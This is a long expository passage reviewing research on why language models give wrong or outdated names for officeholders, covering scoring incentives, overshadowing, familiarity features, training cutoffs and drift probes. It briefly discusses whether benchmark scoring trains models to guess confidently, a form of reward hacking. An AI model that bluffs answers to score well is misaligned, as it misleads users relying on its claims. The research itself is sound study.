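The theorem explains errors about obscure mayors better than errors about heads of government. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. Chancellors and presidents also appear many times, so the share of facts that appear only once is close to zero and the theorem's bound is uninformative. An answer such as "Olaf Scholz" needs a different explanation, which is that the fact was common in the training text but has since changed.

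For lesser offices, the theorem accounts for less of the error when there are few plausible rivals. A model that has no information and gives every possible answer the same probability will get a birthday wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time, and the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 99.5%. If the same model is asked which of five local politicians is mayor, it is wrong 80% of the time, but the bound guarantees only 50%, because |V|/|E| is now 2/4 (the right name and "I don't know", against four wrong names). With two candidates, the model is wrong half the time and the bound guarantees nothing.

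The number of competing names depends on the training text. If the text never mentions a town's politics, thousands of names are about equally plausible, and the comparison with birthdays is a good one. If it covers the last election in detail, perhaps three or four names are plausible.

Names of officeholders are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. It treats the right answer to each question as a uniformly random choice, independent of every other answer. Mayors tend to belong to the party that wins locally and to have names common in the region, and many have served on the council first. A language model can learn these patterns and guess better than chance. The patterns narrow the list of candidates but don't identify one person, so they also make wrong guesses more believable.

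Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound has a similar problem, because it relies on a regularity assumption that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without such an assumption, the bound weakens as the corpus grows relative to the number of unseen plausible statements, until it guarantees nothing. That number is small for offices with few credible alternative names. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect invented names for poorly documented offices, but nobody can use it to calculate how many.

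### How test scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a name, and developers do train for this. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use favor guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Any guess with a chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

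"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors 5 or 6, so it may also favour guessing. These scores matter because developers use them to choose between models and training methods. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives about three times as many wrong answers.

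Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the penalty for an error is t/(1−t). An answer with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − (1−q)·t/(1−t), which is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, a mistake the published version corrects.)

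| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard: it wrote two answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models. It also reduced accuracy, for instance from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every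 model's score at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that, without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Telling a model the penalty for an error is evidently no substitute for training it to act on that penalty, and users rarely state one anyway.

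Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search does not find the current mayor of a small town, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess over admitting the failure.

### Disputes about the cause

The weakest part of the account is the step from how models are scored to how they behave. A model might give a wrong name because it can't retrieve the right one, or because training has rewarded it for always answering. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. It compares obscure real items with unanswerable questions. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either, but the honest response differs. The study presents this as a complement to the theory, not a refutation. The criticism is still fair, and the *Nature* experiment does not fully answer it, because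 it shows which system a developer would prefer under each scoring rule but not how much of today's guessing the old rules produced.

Post-training also adds to the pressure from benchmarks. Much of it relies on human ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference. Language models that grade other models' answers also favour long answers, even when these contain errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats post-training on human preferences as a cause of hallucination separate from the statistical one. If that is right, new benchmark rules would help only partly, because raters would still reward confident wrong names. Kalai and colleagues could accept this, since they argue only that evaluations set the wrong incentives,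 not that they directly cause hallucinations.

Other researchers think that better incentives cannot solve the problem. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) holds that hallucination follows inevitably from the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It draws on a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match every computable "ground truth" function on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply with their database that answers "I don't know" to anything not on its list. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the ground truth as a hallucination, including an abstention. Their proof rules out a model that is always right, but it does not show that a model without a mayor's name has to make one up.

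Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe confident hallucination as a failure of calibration and want developers to train for calibration directly. Kalai and Vempala, who find that calibration produces false statements, use the word differently. They mean that a model generates each kind of statement about as often as the training text does. When discussing hallucination, Hu and colleagues mean that a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being correct. A model can be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense and still state a random birthday without expressing any doubt. Kalai and colleagues want something close to calibration in Hu and colleagues' sense, since their penalties favor a model that answers only when it is likely to be right.

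### Why the wrong name is often a related one

The recorded errors tend to name people with some link to the question, as when Copilot named Scholz as his party's lead candidate for the European Parliament. The points above do not explain this pattern, because a model that lacked the right name could in theory pick any politician.

One likely reason is that models replace rare names with more frequent ones. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared models' wrong answers with the correct ones. In roughly 40% to 70% of errors, the wrong entity was more popular than the right one, and in 20% to 40% it appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right one did. These figures support a moderate effect at most. If right and wrong names were drawn at random from the same pool, the wrong one would be more popular about half the time, which is within the first range, and in most errors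 the wrong answer did not appear with the subject more often than the right one. However, how often the right answer appeared with the subject predicted accuracy better than any other measure in the study, so a model is more likely to name a mayor correctly if the mayor's name often appears with the town's than if the mayor is merely famous.

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorted 200 errors by hand into uncertain responses, irrelevant information and wrong entities, and found no significant correlation between the type of error and the popularity of the subject. In every case, the model could produce the correct fact when the prompt was worded differently. Popularity may affect whether a model learns a fact, but not which type of error it makes when it fails to recall one.

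*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the crowding-out effect under controlled conditions. In its opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". The words "North Korea" are so strongly associated with his name that "singer" has too little influence on the answer. The paper uses the term "overshadowing" for cases like this, where a common association suppresses the part of the question that should have changed the answer.

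For the experiment, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. The statements came in pairs of groups that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and one group was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. They measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, and divided this by how often it answered the common question correctly to get the relative hallucination rate. If these figures are 45% and 90%, the rate is 0.5.

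This rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the popularity ratio, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 added as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. It rose in the same way with the size of the model and with the length of the wording relative to the part that distinguishes the rare question. The pattern also held when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models of up to 13 billion parameters on made-up facts in ordinary language.

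Political questions often have the structure that Zhang and colleagues describe. "Who is the deputy mayor of Hamburg?" differs by one word from the question about the mayor, which the training text answers far more often. "Who led the Social Democrats' list for the European Parliament in 2024?" names a party that also appears in thousands of sentences about the chancellor. Overshadowing would explain why Scholz's name came up, though nobody has traced that answer inside Copilot. The result about model size is that when a common and a rare association compete, the common one has a greater advantage in a larger model, at least up to the sizes tested. This does not mean that larger models make more factual errors overall, since they also learn more rare facts.

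### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

A model that has learned to abstain needs an internal sign of when to do it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

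Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of entity. "LeBron James" set off a "known" feature, and the made-up player "Wilson Brown" set off an "unknown" one. To test whether these features affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while asking the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The features also changed how much attention later parts of the network paid to the name, and the model retrieves facts about the name through this attention.

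In a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default for almost any question from a user. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this default, and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not suppress it, so the model responds with an apology. Artificially activating the "known entity" features for Batkin makes the model name a sport for him, apparently at random, such as chess in one case.

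The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes the name in the question but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His familiar name had weakly activated the "known" features, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse to answer. The circuit explains only part of the behavior, since interventions on it had to be very strong to change the answer.

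Questions about officeholders seem especially open to this kind of misfire because they usually name a place or an office and ask for a person. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about Wyoming or the European Parliament without learning who is running in a given race. If the familiar place suppresses "I don't know", the model produces a name, and common associations help determine which one. The experiments used questions about basketball players and researchers, so applying their results to politicians is an inference that none of them tested.

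Brzezinka's more recent *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) shows that recognizing a name and abstaining are separate abilities. The study tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones. A probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) could tell real names from invented ones in all four model families before the model had written a word. Its score also clearly tracked how well known a real name was, but only in the families adapted to Polish, where the rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 (1 would be perfect agreement). In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, so the score was about the same for an obscure writer as for a famous one.

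Gemma-4-12B was the only model that refused questions spontaneously. In tests on a smaller, earlier set of names, Brzezinka lowered the model's internal familiarity signal, which raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%. Raising the signal cut refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B confidently invented answers to questions about obscure people, and even for the best-known tenth of the names, only 16% of its answers were correct. The probe could tell real names from invented ones inside Qwen3 too, but the model's training had not tied that signal to "I don't know".

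## Why models keep naming former officeholders

Officeholders change, but pages written during each one's term stay online. A model learns "Chancellor Merkel", "Chancellor Scholz" and "Chancellor Merz" from sentences that were true when they were written.

Training data often contains more mentions of a former officeholder than of the current one. If news sites mentioned the German chancellor equally often every month, a model with a cutoff in early September 2025 would have learned from about ten mentions of "Chancellor Scholz" for every one of "Chancellor Merz", because Scholz had spent 41 months in office and Merz four. The right name would be in the training data, but with the kind of imbalance that produced overshadowing in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

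This does not hold for every office. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that web collections contain more recent documents than old ones, because people update old pages and publish more each year. A model can therefore name the newest officeholder once that person has served for a few years. It is more likely to name the predecessor if the handover came shortly before the training cutoff or if the predecessor served for a long time. If the handover came after the cutoff, the new officeholder may appear in the training text as a candidate or a deputy, but never as the officeholder.

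### Names without dates

Sentences about officeholders rarely include a date, and ordinary training ignores the date of the page. The training text therefore contains conflicting answers, and the model ends up with low confidence in each of them, which Dhingra and colleagues call averaging. To study this, they built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements covering 2010 to 2020 whose correct answers depend on the year, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". They trained two copies of a model on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018, adding the year at the start of each text for only one copy.

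The copy trained with dates did slightly better on those years, scoring 29.6 against the undated copy's 28.1 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer. When only the dated copy was right, the undated copy had often given the name that was more prominent in the training years. A model trained without dates also did worse on facts that held for less than five years, which covers a single term in most elected offices.

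Models do pick up some dates from the text itself. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that a small Llama model gave to Joe Biden and Donald Trump being the US president, each after a phrase stating the date. As the date changed, the more probable name switched in line with the two men's terms. US presidents are an easy case, though. The paper's test, TimeShift, requires a model to date more than 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024. The best model chose the right year for 55% of them and the exact day for 2%.

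### What a model treats as the present

"Who is the US president?" contains no date, so the answer depends on what the model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues had models continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" and noted the year at which the continuations switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Across 13 base models, that year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

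Although the models' verb tenses were nearly up to date, their facts were often outdated. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked two small OLMo 2 models, with training data up to late 2023, for the "most recent" answer to 18 recurring questions. Six were about political offices, including the German chancellor and the British prime minister, and most of the others were about prizes and sporting events. The base models gave the answer current at the cutoff 4% of the time and a real but older one 81% of the time. The remaining 15% of answers were not valid for any date. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions, and the figure for current answers rose to 25%.

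These models have one and seven billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial assistants. But they show that training a model on text from 2023 is not enough to make it give the answer for 2023.

Stating today's date in the prompt doesn't solve this. When van Adrichem and colleagues instructed a model to treat some other year as the current one, it repeated that year in 94.6% of cases but changed its verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Even if a model took full account of the date, it would still lack the names of new officeholders.

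### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the *effective* cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source reflects, and finds that the two often differ drastically. One cause is that a web crawl made in 2023 collects many pages written years earlier. Another is that developers try to delete duplicate pages but miss near-copies, such as older versions of the same encyclopedia article. Both add mentions of former officeholders to the training text.

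In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for each model's knowledge cutoff by asking it 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure located the dates at which the scores suddenly fell.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Measured drops | Refusals after the last drop |
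|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
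| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

For GPT-4o, all three dates agree. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the measured drop comes ten months before the stated cutoff. Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023, after the measured drop but before the stated cutoff. News that prominent may still have reached the model, but news of a new mayor in the same month probably did not. Claude Sonnet 4 has two drops, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest reflect different stages of training. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 for most of the next two years, and 0.05 after that. A change of officeholder in 2024 falls in the middle period, when the model's coverage was partial.

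The differences in the last column affect what a user sees. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly every question about events after its last drop, while GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 4B usually answered anyway. Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable, since GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years too early, even compared with its measured cutoff.

The measured dates are not exact either. A model that has learned in post-training to decline questions about recent events scores badly on those questions even if its training text covered the events. Different methods can also give very different dates for the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Meta states a cutoff of December 2023, while *LLMLagBench* finds a drop in March 2023. The version of the verb-tense method that includes months gives April 2023. A method from *Dated Data*, which looks for the dated version of Wikipedia text that a model predicts best,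 gives May 2019. A model can have learned news from early 2023 and still have learned a country's ministers from a much older version of the page that lists them.

### Former holders and invented names

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of answers that have gone out of date. It uses dated records from Wikidata, a public database, on heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations, and owners. The records gave the researchers 1,342 facts and 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. They kept only years in which the position had a single holder throughout, so that each question had one right answer. They put the questions to six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

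A fact has *drifted* for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in April 2026, when the researchers copied the database. They categorize each answer by whether the fact has drifted and whose name the model gave. In their example, Llama 2 answered "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" with Tom Wolf. Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023, four months after Llama 2's cutoff. The table applies their rules to other possible answers and to Mistral 7B, whose cutoff came after the handover.

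| Name given for 2024 | Llama 2 (cutoff September 2022) | Mistral 7B (cutoff September 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Shapiro, governor from 2023 | Right, but outside the five main categories | Stable-correct |
| Tom Wolf, governor 2015–2023 | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| Tom Corbett, governor 2011–2015 | Stale-recall | Anachronism |
| Someone with no recorded term | Confabulation | A further group, "stable-confab" |

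"Wolf" is the same wrong answer in both columns, but the cause differs. Llama 2 would be repeating the latest correct name from its training period. Mistral's training period included eight months of Shapiro's term, so its "Wolf" would be a failure to recall the newer name. "Confabulation" here means any answer about a drifted fact that matches nobody in the records, which differs from both meanings in the dispute over terms.

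An appendix gives the number of answers in each category, which the next table converts to percentages of all 3,511.

| Model | Stable-correct | Anachronism | Stale-recall | Obsolete-current | Confabulation | Stable-confab | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 46 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 55 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 59 | 3 |
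| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 76 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 54 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 65 | 7 |

When a fact had drifted and the model got it wrong, it usually gave a name that matched nobody on record. It named a former holder in 14% (Qwen) to 48% (Gemma 2 9B) of cases. Unmatched names were even more common when the fact had not drifted, although the "stable-confab" category also includes some real holders whom the model placed in the wrong year. Some unmatched names may also be right answers that the software failed to recognize, or real holders missing from Wikidata.

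Most of these questions are probably harder than the ones people ask about politics. Some are about the coaches of minor football clubs or the owners of little-known companies, which fits the account of rare facts in the previous section. Elbadry and colleagues do not give separate counts for heads of government, so the published figures can't confirm whether former holders make up more of the errors there. They may well do so, because previous prime ministers appear so often in the training text.

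### The chance that an office has changed

Anyone with a list of past officeholders can estimate how likely an answer is to be out of date, without looking at the model at all. Elbadry and colleagues use a formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event:

**s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t_q − τ)]**

Here τ is the model's cutoff, t_q is the date the question is about, and ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff. The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, so the chance of no change shrinks exponentially with time, and s is the chance of at least one change.

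If an office changes hands every four years on average, ρ is 0.25. The chance that it has a new holder two years after the cutoff is s = 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%. After four years it is 63%. For an office that changes hands every ten years on average, the chance after two years is 18%.

Assuming a constant rate of change is crude for elected offices. Pennsylvania limits its governors to two consecutive terms, so Wolf was certain to leave in January 2023. Newspapers had covered the race to succeed him for months before Llama 2's cutoff. With one change every eight years, the formula gives a 15% chance of a new governor by January 2024. It also gives a zero chance of change for any post with no recorded change before the cutoff, no matter how much time has passed since the cutoff.

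The formula still works fairly well. Its AUROC was 0.71 over all four kinds of fact and 0.79 for heads of government. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random question whose answer has changed than to a random question whose answer hasn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.0. Because AUROC measures only how well a method ranks questions, a method with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms if few of the answers it checks are out of date.

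### A probe for outdated answers

The main experiment tested whether the model's internal activity contains a better signal than the formula. At each layer, a model represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and a high total means the fact has probably changed. Elbadry and colleagues recorded the numbers when the model began its answer, trained the probe on 80% of the facts, and tested it on the rest. They put all questions about a given office in the same group so that the probe could not memorize which offices had changed.

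The year in the question was a more serious problem. An answer can have changed after the cutoff only if the question asks about a date after the cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting "2025" in the prompt. With all years included, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers trained and tested only on questions about years after the cutoff, it fell to between 0.80 (Gemma 2 9B) and 0.93 (Mistral), which is the better measure. For heads of government, the average was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for the formula on the same questions.

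Two further checks tested whether the probe simply reacts to old names or to the wording of the question. In the first, it gave much higher scores to stale-recall answers than to anachronisms, although both name a former holder. In the second, the researchers gave identical questions to two models whose cutoffs fell on either side of a handover. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart. Each model had its own probe, trained with its own cutoff, so some of that difference could come from the probes rather than the models.

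The probe probably detects hints in the training text that a change was coming, such as term limits, announced retirements, scheduled elections and a history of short tenures, since the change itself happened after training ended. In support of this explanation, the probe worked better for facts whose holders often appeared near dates in a large public collection of web text (0.95 for the top quarter, 0.78 for the bottom). However, that collection is only a stand-in for the models' real training data, and nobody has traced the signal to particular hints.

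Methods based on the model's confidence did little better than chance at the same task, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. These methods included the probability of the chosen words, the agreement between repeated answers, and probes trained to detect falsehood or uncertainty. A model that learned "Governor Wolf" from thousands of pages produces it as readily as a name that is still correct. In about 31% of stale-recall answers, the model was more confident than in its typical correct answer.

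The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because they were built to find wrong answers, not changed facts. These models also gave wrong answers to most questions whose facts had not changed, so low confidence could not distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones. Elbadry and colleagues acknowledge the difference in purpose. They also ran a comparison using only answers that named a real holder, which avoids much of the problem. When each method could select 20% of the questions for checking, the drift probe found 66% of the stale errors on average, and the best other method found 34%.

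### Competing names inside the model

A model can give an answer even when its internal activity shows that the answer may be out of date. To explain this, Elbadry and colleagues argue that the names of several officeholders compete while the model retrieves an answer, and that this competition leaves a trace that has little effect on the output.

Researchers started with pairs of prompts that differed only in the year and had different correct answers. When they copied part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into the other, this largely restored the answer for the year in the prompt they had copied from. The models therefore link officeholders to years to some extent, and use the year in the question to choose between them.

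Next they calculated the average difference in internal activity between stale and correct answers about heads of government. When they added this difference to a model's activity, the outdated name became less likely relative to the current holder's name. In Llama 2 it became about 34 times less likely, almost entirely because the old name's score fell. In Gemma 2 9B the current holder's score also rose substantially.

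Removing the same difference changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers and fewer than 10% of Mistral's and Llama 3.1's. Researchers can shift a model from one name to another by amplifying this difference, but the model does not seem to rely on it when answering normally.

This part of the study is less secure than the probe results. The researchers point out that amplifying a signal can affect a model through routes it doesn't normally use. The signal they amplified is also almost unrelated to the one the drift probe reads, and it produced similar shifts when the original answer was correct or invented. It therefore seems to reflect competition between names in general, which could be strong even when the model's answer is still correct.

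Stale and invented answers also look much alike in how the model's layers build up the output, but a separate probe of the model's internal activity could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Readers can't tell which kind they have from the text alone. A developer with access to the internal activity could in principle warn them that "this person used to hold the office" or "this name may be made up."

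### Checking only some answers

Looking up every answer takes time and money, so Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of questions. Each method ranked the questions, and the system looked up the ones that method ranked highest.

| Method of choosing what to check | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 24% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
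| Uncertainty about the first word (first-token entropy) | 45% |
| Formula based on past changes | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The formula uses only a list of dates, yet it beat every confidence-based method. The probe found more of the stale facts than the formula did but missed 37% of them. On the 8% of questions about posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the probe found 48% of the stale facts and first-token entropy found 44%.

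In the simulation, every lookup returned the right answer, which real web searches do not always do. The study also reports overall accuracy after the lookups, but those figures imply that the models answered about 65% of questions correctly without help. In the category counts, at most 22% of answers are stable-correct, so the two sets of figures must have been counted differently. The share of stale facts found is therefore the safer result to quote.

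The six models have at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and none has a cutoff later than June 2024. Their answers were at most 25 tokens long, so the study does not show whether the signal survives in a long reply that mixes current and outdated names. The probe also requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The probe transfers fairly well to new kinds of fact. In an extended set of 18 kinds, a probe trained on 17 scored 0.82 on average on the one left out.

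### Models from 2026 without web search

Larger and newer models also name former officeholders when they cannot search. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) collected 751 cases in which someone left an office between February and June 2026, after every cutoff that the developers of its eight models had stated. Those who left included Anne Hidalgo, mayor of Paris until 28 March, and Viktor Orbán, prime minister of Hungary until 9 May.

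For each case, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote five requests for suggestions that called for a current officeholder without naming one or asking who held the office. One was for leaders of major European capitals who could sign a pledge on the "15-minute city", an idea closely associated with Hidalgo. Each model answered every request three times with search turned off. The table shows how many of the 3,755 requests each model answered all three times as if the departed person were still in office.

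| Model | Stated cutoff | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 1,712 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 766 | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None stated | 589 | 16% |
| GLM-5.1 | None stated | 453 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | None stated | 397 | 11% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | None stated | 353 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 299 | 8% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | December 2024 | 185 | 5% |

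Phukan and colleagues used these counts only to select requests for a later test with web search, and they are not error rates for questions such as "Who is the mayor of Paris?" A model would not be counted if it suggested other people, some of whom might also have left office, or if it named Hidalgo in only two answers out of three. MiMo has the oldest stated cutoff and the lowest count, so a low count does not mean that a model is up to date. Gemini's count may be high partly because it also wrote the requests, and a person it treated as an obvious candidate when writing them would probably come up again in its answers.

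No model could have learned from its training text that these people had left, unless its real cutoff was later than the stated one. But some of the departures were predictable. Hidalgo announced in November 2024, before any of the stated cutoffs, that she would not run again in the March 2026 election, which indicated when her term would end.

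## How error rates are counted, and what tests without web search show

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and evaluators disagree about what counts as an opportunity. Phukan and colleagues counted whole requests. If they had counted single answers, the same replies would have produced different percentages. Most published hallucination rates involve a similar choice.

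### Three rates from one set of answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions, and the model declines 50 of them and gets 10 of the other 50 wrong. Its error rate is 10% per question (10 of 100) and 20% per attempted answer (10 of 50). Someone about to ask a question has a 10% chance of getting a false answer, but once the model has answered, the chance that the answer is false is 20%.

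Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes another figure, the "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. For the model in the example, this is 10 out of 60, or 17%. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, regardless of how often that happens, so a model that got 98 questions right and 2 wrong would have a rate of 100%.

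The next table adds two pairs of real models from 2025. The first pair is the SimpleQA example from Kalai and colleagues, with its full figures. The second pair comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, errors and easy items. The last two columns, and the "wrong" column for the second pair, are calculated from the published figures. All numbers are percentages.

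| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 17 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 44 | 5 | 46 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 16 | 65 | 46 | 20 |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are equally reliable when they answer. Claude Opus 4 answers much less often, so it gives far fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones.

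Haas and colleagues rank models by an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. GPT-5 scores 52.3 and Claude Opus 4 scores 28.3. This ranking suits someone who will check every answer. Someone who wants a minister's name to put on a letter might prefer Claude Opus 4, because they can find the name with one search if the model refuses to answer but may not notice if it gives a wrong one.

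### Claims and whole documents

A voter guide or a briefing contains many statements, and an evaluator can report the share of statements that are wrong or the share of documents with at least one error. If a document makes 40 statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one error is about 33%.

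This assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. A model that names the wrong person as mayor will probably get the mayor's party and previous career wrong too. If errors cluster like this, fewer documents contain errors, but those that do contain several. With the rate per claim fixed at 1%, the share of documents with an error could be as low as 1%, if every faulty document were wrong in every claim, or as high as 40%, if no document had more than one error.

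OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, gives error rates per claim and per response for real ChatGPT requests. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-5's reasoning version, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. An average o3 response made 7.7 correct claims, which implies about nine claims in all. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses that long would contain at least one. The published 22% is much lower partly because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors tend to occur together in the same responses.

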